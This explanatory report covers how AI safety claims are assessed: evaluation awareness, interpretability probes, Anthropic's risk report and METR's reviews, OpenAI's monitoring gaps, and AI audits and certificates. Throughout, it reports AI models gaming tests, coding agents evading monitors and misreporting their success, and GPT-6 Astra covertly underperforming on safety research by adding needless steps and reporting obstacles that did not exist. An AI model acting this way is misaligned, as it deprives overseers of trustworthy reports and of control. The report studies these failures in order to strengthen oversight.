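Suppose instead that the model recognises a share d of the tests rather than all of them, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1 × (1 − d), and the zero-failure formula gives the number of failure-free tests an assessor would need to rule out such a model with 95% confidence.

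| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 90% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 29,956 |
| All | No number is enough |

These figures are illustrative and assume the model recognises each test independently of the others. In practice, tests from one laboratory may share a giveaway, and a model that detects it in one test may detect it in all of them.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to the most serious claims: that a model has no hidden objectives, does not strategically deceive people and will not escape control. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims about bias or robustness, and for showing that a model has a certain ability. A safety claim can be true and still be "fragile", their term for a claim that an independent party cannot check under comparable conditions or that rests on the wrong kind of evidence.

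They also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and concluded that the high-consequence requirements tend to assume more access to a model than outside verifiers have. This conclusion depends partly on their judgement of what each document assumes, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original text.

One objection is that aviation and medicine regulate dangerous products using tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand comparatively well how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products will meet. This is broadly fair, though the MCAS approval shows that aircraft engineers can also misjudge those conditions. A more basic difference is that a flight-control computer does not change its behaviour because it recognises a test, as an AI model may.

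### More realistic tests

Developers can try to reduce how often a model recognises a test, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use has no way to behave well only in tests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed replays of real conversations that, by one measure, are close to indistinguishable from real use. Models detected an evaluation in the replays about as often as they did in production, and far less often than in traditional tests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has begun to build scenarios from real internal transcripts with realistic infrastructure behind them. Tests built from real incidents have also proved useful for OpenAI's long-horizon model, which behaved more safely in use after its developers improved its results on them.

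However, a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's account, each generation is better at spotting synthetic data, obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction, and inconsistencies in the replies of simulated tools. A model can recognise even a replay of a real conversation if a simulated tool returns something odd. The comparison by Williams and colleagues would not detect a model that recognised the replays but did not show it.

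A second difficulty is that ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. An assessor who wants to know what a model would do with such a chance has to invent one, and the invented chance is likely to make the test recognisable.

Assessors can also measure how much recognition affects a model's behaviour without having to fool the model. They can run the same cases several times while telling the model different things about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the results barely change, the model's guesses about the test probably have little effect on its behaviour. This works less well on a model that does not believe what it is told.

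### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu prefer to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property, such as deception, from those numbers. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model, and the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data.

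A 1% rate of false alarms is low for research but may be high in practice. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 97% of them will flag those 97 along with 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in 11 is correct. The flags are still useful for choosing which answers a person should examine. It is harder to know whether a probe trained on deception staged by researchers will detect deception that arose by itself.

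Seth and Sankarapu propose combining three kinds of evidence to support a claim that a property is absent: a probe that meets a threshold fixed in advance, an experiment that disables parts of the network to see whether the behaviour depends on them, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They acknowledge that the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might simply replace one fragile kind of assurance with another. They answer that agreement between independent methods would be more convincing than any one result. If a trial showed that outsiders could not reproduce the evidence, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask developers for narrower claims.

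Access and scale are more immediate obstacles. The methods require a model's weights or activations, which outside verifiers seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments are feasible now in secure computing environments for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of methods is not yet feasible for the largest models.

Anthropic has that access to its own models and uses it to look for evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

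This method can find awareness that a model never puts into words, which is an advance on reading its reasoning. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader knows that the audit results deserve less confidence but not whether they make the model look too safe or too dangerous. Anthropic says that its measures are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It intends to keep other lines of argument for safety alongside its behavioural tests.

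### Evidence from real use

Volkswagen was caught when its cars' emissions were measured on the road. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a record of its ordinary work. OpenAI argues that evidence from real conversations is less affected by models acting differently in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading a monitor appeared in around 2% of sessions (roughly 170), as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert.

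These agents did not hide their behaviour well enough to escape a search of the records. If a kind of misbehaviour never appeared in 8,600 independent sessions, and the search missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 2,900 sessions. A model with a hidden objective might misbehave only in circumstances rarer than that. Evidence from real use also arrives after people have begun to depend on the model.

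It can nevertheless reveal faults that a model's written reasoning does not. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra safety research to do, they noticed that it was adding unnecessary steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their account. In most of these sessions the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors raised no alarm.

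The researchers then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was presented as capabilities work, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

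This partly answers Seth and Sankarapu. The researchers found a covert tendency from behaviour alone, by comparing what the model did under two descriptions of the same work. This worked because the tendency affected everyday tasks and Astra did not suppress it in the test. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without evidence from model internals, before models went into use. The Astra case does not meet that condition, because the researchers first came across the problem in their own work and nobody has shown that a hidden objective caused it.

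## Outside reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety claims in 2026

No single test can rule out a hidden objective, so AI companies have begun to combine several kinds of evidence in written arguments that outsiders can examine. Anthropic published one in August 2026, and METR, the research organisation that struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed two of its sections. That summer, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents.

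### How a frontier safety case is built

A safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) starts from a top-level claim, such as "using this model inside the company carries a low risk of catastrophe". The developer divides this claim into subclaims, and divides those again until evidence can support each one directly. The developer also writes down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the subclaims and the subclaims to the top-level claim.

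Researchers adapted the method to AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, that safeguards such as monitoring would stop a model that could, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one even without safeguards, or that AI advisers that have earned credibility judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with the first argument and to need the others as models improved.

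Later that year, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, decides how to run the tests, and explains how the results support the claim of inability. Every step requires an assumption. For instance, if the test tasks are harder than the tasks a real criminal needs help with, a model could fail all of them and still be dangerous.

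Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind in the summer of 2025, about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. It also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. This is an inference from the assessed models to later ones, but the stated scope at least lets a reader ask whether a new model falls within it.

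### Why a success shows more than a failure

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task on 5% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries a hundred times has a 99% chance of at least one. Test results therefore put only a lower bound on what a model can do. Anyone claiming an upper bound must also argue that nobody else could get much more out of the model than the testers did.

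That argument depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's abilities. They can improve the prompts, supply better tools, allow more attempts and computing time, or train the model further on similar tasks. If the score stops rising as they add effort, they have some reason, though not a strong one, to think they are near the limit of the model's abilities. A new technique may raise the score again, and a model that deliberately underperforms would produce the same plateau.

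Testers also need to match the budgets of the people they are worried about. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. A test that spends a few hundred dollars on each task provides little evidence of what those employees' agents could do.

Testers who want an upper bound on a model's ability also need tasks that the model can't do, and these are running out. METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it some tasks that are easy for it and some that are too hard. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the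 estimate is only 2.4 times the lower limit. The interval is lopsided because METR had very few tasks that could rule out a much stronger model, though it had plenty that could rule out a much weaker one.

Lee suggests that METR could add harder tasks, but sees a deeper problem in using tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, when much real work is none of these. A model could have a very long time horizon and still be poor at running a research project where nobody has specified what to do next. A high score may therefore overstate what a model can do at work, but without harder tasks, METR cannot measure how good the model is at the kind of problem METR can set.

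In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported on METR's tests of public models for abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. They found that these abilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. This is a problem for inability arguments, because developers need a reliable upper bound on what models can do more as the models improve, but existing tests become less able to provide one.

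### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and also rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) "low". The personal site ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company was less confident in the R&D rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated and no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones.

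Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the misalignment rating on eight numbered claims, most of which concern four kinds of misalignment. The four include pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and context-dependent misalignment, which would affect it only in certain circumstances.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
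|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low | No separate claim |

Two more claims support the whole argument. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The other is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The argument thus combines inability, safeguards and trustworthiness, so the conclusion may still hold if one of them is weak.

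The risk from pervasive misalignment is the chance that it exists multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. To use invented numbers, if "very unlikely" meant a 1% chance that it exists and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance that the safeguards work, the risk would be 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. The 60% has to be the safeguards' chance of working against a model that really is pervasively misaligned. Such a model might also misbehave when Anthropic uses it to write security code or monitor other models, which may be why Anthropic claims less for its safeguards in this case.

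Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for its claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment of the finished models. It says each line makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion has to come from combining them.

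Several lines of evidence support a safety claim more strongly if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of pervasive misalignment, and each independent line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines reduce the chance to 0.3%. If the four overlap enough to count as only two, the chance falls to 2.7%, nearly nine times as high. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant flight software, where separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

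Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones may overlap as evidence because both draw on how models behave when people examine them. Evaluation awareness could therefore make both look better than they should. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, and it was METR's main disagreement in March 2026 when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The other limitations Anthropic lists are that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

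Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may well have caught mistakes in it, but its opinion on whether Claude is trustworthy deserves little weight.

### The terms of three reviews

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument just described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. METR and Redwood also published a summary of their work at OpenAI, which The Straits Times described in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

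| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Automated R&D review, 5 November | OpenAI pilot, 22 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The claim that risk from misaligned models is low | The claim that catastrophic risk from automated R&D is low | How much agent activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could avoid monitoring |
| Access | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
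| Company's power over the published text | Could redact any part or veto publication | Could redact non-public information | Could redact sensitive information from a broad summary |
| What METR could tell readers about redactions | That Anthropic made none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |

### Reading the report without the evidence

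Jurkovic and colleagues call their misalignment review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

Reviewers who see only the developer's document can check whether its subclaims together justify the conclusion and whether the developer has left something out, but not whether its factual claims are true. METR's agreement is therefore a second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning, but METR relied on Anthropic for the facts.

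A company can honestly get its own facts wrong. The August report disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The company had not noticed earlier, and it revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse, according to ai.rud.is. An outsider who read a description of the classifiers in 2025 might have found the argument for them sound, even though it rested on the unstated and false assumption that they were switched on.

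Preparing raw records for outside reviewers can expose such errors before the reviewers read them. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations, found three incidents, and published that count. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

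### A weak argument for a conclusion that held

Automated R&D is a concern because AI systems could speed up AI development so much that dangerous abilities appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating R&D in any field. METR published its review of that argument in May, after seeing some non-public material.

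METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report supported it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even a larger survey of this kind would prove little. If 20 employees answered and none thought the model could replace a researcher, up to 14% of similar employees could still think so under the zero-failure bound. More importantly, people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%.

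METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it can do all the work. This kind of fault lies in the step from subclaim to conclusion, so a reviewer can find it without privileged access.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and no one had publicly reported automating a field with it. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right in February, but a reader who trusted the rating because of Anthropic's argument would have been right partly by luck. The lack of public reports is also an absence of evidence, but after months of heavy public use it is more informative than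 finding nothing in a short test.

### The July models and the early-warning threshold

METR had much better evidence for the August report. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

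These two conclusions are compatible. An early-warning threshold should prompt a developer to strengthen its safeguards before they are urgently needed, so it is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low. Reporting only that the reviewers found the risk low would leave out what METR said about the months ahead. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its February report, so the two reports' findings on whether a model had reached it are not directly comparable.

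Much of METR's reasoning is in a longer report on acceleration that it published with the review. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI itself and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. At twice the old rate, the nine months before July 2026 would have brought 18 months' worth of progress, with a range of 12 to 27 months across the interval. If the threshold is near a doubling, the interval is too wide to show whether the models had crossed it, so "plausible" seems fair.

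Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, went further. She wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding it.

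Later in November, OpenAI published its own figures and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Mother Jones judged OpenAI's published data richer than what METR could print. AI may be helping Anthropic more than OpenAI, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

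Internal evidence is worth including in such an assessment, even if the public can't see all of it. One estimate of the speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included recent models that Anthropic used internally. Tests of public models alone, such as those by Kinniment and colleagues, would miss part of a trend that starts inside the companies.

### What METR's judgement offers a reader

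*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the acceleration report's opening reposted by uncutnews.ch, includes METR's explanation of how these redactions limit the report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR therefore says that the report is not transparent about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal on a question this important.

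METR offers a conclusion from people who have seen the data, an account of where redactions affected it, and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much stronger evidence than the company's own word. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis or find errors in it, as METR did with the February survey.

Readers who rely on METR's judgement also have to consider its independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can work inside them only as long as they allow it. One co-author of the acceleration report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this, and its updated rules would require a researcher in that position to withdraw from the work. None of this suggests that the findings are biased, and Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed the one about its threshold. Still, readers would have less need to consider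 METR's independence if they could see the evidence themselves.

### Inside OpenAI's monitoring system

The OpenAI pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI uses AI agents widely in its own work and has monitors check what they do. METR and Redwood examined how much of that activity the monitors covered and whether an agent could get around them, which are more concrete questions than the level of risk.

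The two researchers had what they called "a deep level of access". They worked with an escort, on computers that never left OpenAI's premises. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that, for agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the monitoring system could cover between 75% and 94% of the traffic.

This figure limits what OpenAI can conclude when its monitors find little misbehaviour. If the monitors catch 90% of the serious misbehaviour in the traffic they cover, and such misbehaviour is equally common in the rest, they would catch between 68% and 85% of it overall. If an agent could tell which traffic was unmonitored and misbehaved mainly there, the monitors would catch a much smaller share.

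The researchers also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. By reading the code, they could find gaps that no agent had yet used, which someone who only watched the agents at work could not do. They could be certain of the weaknesses they found, but two people working for three weeks could not show that there were no others.

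OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The repairs may work well, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI, unlike the evidence for the faults, which comes from outsiders. The two organisations could check the repairs fairly easily by testing the same vulnerabilities again, though this would not reveal any new ones that the repairs had introduced.

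The findings apply to the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the research. The coverage estimate is therefore not current, and it does not test OpenAI's later statement, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, that monitors cover all of that model's tool use. METR had also set fixed dates for an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. When systems change every few weeks, readers can use such dates to judge how outdated the findings are.

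METR had deeper access than in some of its earlier work, but the publication terms were tighter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. AI companies worry that evaluators who have worked inside one of them could take its secrets to a rival, and deeper access exposes more secrets. In the three reviews, METR published without redactions only when Anthropic had shown it nothing beyond the report itself. Both organisations say they expect more transparency in future evaluations. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff.

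### Do safety cases give false comfort?

Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers. He also found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which meant they were collecting support for a conclusion they already held.

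An AI company that has built a model and wants to use it faces the same temptation. Counting a missing survey answer as a "no" is a small error, but it favors the company. A 186-page document can also look more conclusive than it is, especially to readers who read only that the risk is "low".

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. It is also difficult to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

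The August report supports this. Phrases such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" express much less confidence than the one-in-a-billion standard that aviation regulators ask for, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. The argument does not meet a standard of high confidence, and with present methods probably no argument about a leading model could.

Defenders of safety cases reply that requiring a developer to write out its argument exposes the assumptions to challenge. METR's reviews are good evidence for this. Anthropic had shown in February that its rating of "very low" relied on a survey, so METR could point out that the survey was weak and that the argument overlooked dangerous acceleration short of full automation. METR could not have made these criticisms if Anthropic had published only the rating. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was a mistake to be sceptical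 of Anthropic's risk reports at first, because the company has used them to disclose alarming facts that it did not have to reveal. Mowshowitz adds that this judgement assumes Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst facts.

The reply is convincing where critics can see what they are meant to challenge. Anyone can now ask whether Anthropic's four reasons for doubting pervasive misalignment are independent, and researchers elsewhere can test how much evaluation awareness distorts the behaviour those reasons are based on. Nobody outside the two organisations can similarly examine the estimate that progress has doubled, although more depends on it. METR's finding of low risk applies to the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and the company had already released Opus 5.5 by the time METR published the finding in November.

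## Certificates and audits for AI: what each one attests

METR reviewed Anthropic and OpenAI under terms negotiated separately for each review. Few buyers of AI products could arrange anything similar. They are more likely to receive a certificate or a test report from a commercial assessor. The certificate may cover only a company's management procedures, and the test report may cover one chatbot's answers to a set of questions.

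### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certifier's auditors read documents, interview staff and check that the organisation follows its own procedures. Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* reports that the British and Dutch bodies have accredited BSI, the British Standards Institution, to certify organisations to this standard.

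A reader can conclude from the certificate that the organisation had a working system for governing AI at the last audit. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate for any product, so two certified shops could run chatbots that issue forbidden refunds at very different rates.

The facial-recognition company Corsight holds this certificate and also a performance assessment from BSI. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, BSI tested the software on controlled datasets, checked it for bias and examined how it performed on degraded data. A police force that wants to know how well the software recognises faces in blurred footage needs the performance assessment, because the management certificate does not cover this.

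### EU conformity assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk AI system in the EU. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, which include biometrics, employment and law enforcement. The EU has moved the deadline for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In most cases the provider assesses its own system. According to VDE, a German engineering association, this "internal control" means that the provider checks its system, documentation and quality management against the Act. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. Biometric systems need a notified body if the provider has not applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Providers of the other systems in Annex III generally do their own assessments, so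 a recruitment tool can legally go on sale before any outsider has examined it.

A notified body reviews the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, and sometimes the model's capabilities and datasets. For an Annex III system, the certificate is valid for up to four years, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A reader of the certificate can conclude that an outside body found the system met the Act's requirements. If the provider used internal control instead, the reader has only the provider's declaration.

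IT Brief New Zealand reports that EN 18286:2026, a European standard separate from ISO/IEC 42001, covers the quality management that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A company cannot simply use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to meet that requirement.

### BSI's three schemes

On 14 October 2026, BSI announced three further assessments, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The table compares them with the certificates above.

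| Document | Object of the assessment | Criteria | Assessor | How long it holds | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance | The organisation has working procedures |
| EU declaration after internal control | A high-risk system | EU AI Act | The provider | Until a substantial modification | The provider states that the system complies |
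| EU certificate | A high-risk system's documentation and the provider's quality management | EU AI Act | Notified body | Up to four years, or until a substantial modification | An outside body found that they comply |
| BSI biometric pilot | The same | The same | BSI, not yet a notified body | No legal effect | The provider has prepared for the formal assessment |
| BSI language-model report | A finished application | Measures such as correctness and toxicity | BSI | No period reported | The tested version achieved these scores |
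| BSI risk management certificate | The handling of one product's risks | Two risk management frameworks | BSI | No period reported | BSI found that the developer manages the product's risks |

Under the biometric scheme, BSI can only help providers prepare until it is designated as a notified body. It is accredited for this work but is still seeking that designation, so the "accredited CE certification" advertised in its *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* is easy to misread. The German firm DEKRA is in the same position, although Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called it the first "officially authorized" organisation in the field.

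The language-model assessment covers the customer's application, including its prompts, data, retrieval system and guardrails, which is close to the configured system people will use. The report lists strengths and weaknesses, so the reader has to decide whether the scores are good enough. Their precision also depends on the number of test cases. If BSI found no toxic answers in 500 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such answers would be 0.6%.

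BSI's risk management scheme uses the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Both give guidance on managing risk but set no limit on how much risk may remain. A successful developer receives a certificate, a technical report and the "BSI Mark of Trust". Customers will probably see the mark more often than the report, and may think it attests to more than the developer's management of the product's risks.

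BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. That trust is reasonable only if the validation covers what the buyer cares about. Biometric Update suggests asking who the assessor was, what they examined, which requirements they applied and what the certificate will be recognised for. A buyer should also ask which version the assessor examined and when the finding lapses.

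### The AI Assurance Levels

None of these documents shows how much the assessor relied on the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues on outside audits of leading developers, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits on this. A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could find that a company's safeguards are poor.

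| Level | Access and duration | Reliance on the company's statements | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of a model through an interface, plus some internal information, for weeks or a few months | Accepts them largely at face value | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
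| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, sampled logs, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Uses them as a guide but draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and relevant activities, for years | Verifies every material part of the safety case | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
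| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to hardware, with unannounced inspections | Assumes the company may be trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal gives a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks, using only the public-style interface, they found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic seem closest to AAL-2, although they covered only one kind of risk.

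At the first two levels, auditors can detect mistakes and carelessness, but they need AAL-3 to detect most deliberate deception. They would have to establish, for example, that the company had not secretly trained another model. Logs would not be enough, because the company could leave the training run out of them. The auditors would need to account for all the company's large-scale computing, using cryptographic records that the company could not forge. They would also need automated tools that detect undisclosed training and changes in a model's behaviour. At AAL-4 they would also test samples of the hardware for tampering, and several audit teams would work without relying on the same tools or people.

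*Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of publication, because the technology was immature and no company had opened all its activities to outsiders for years at a time. It estimated that with significant early investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

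The levels mainly measure protection against errors and deception by the company. A model that hides an objective during tests could mislead both an honest company and its auditors. Even at AAL-3, some doubt remains because the methods for aligning models may have unknown weaknesses.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary, and Trump described it as morally binding.

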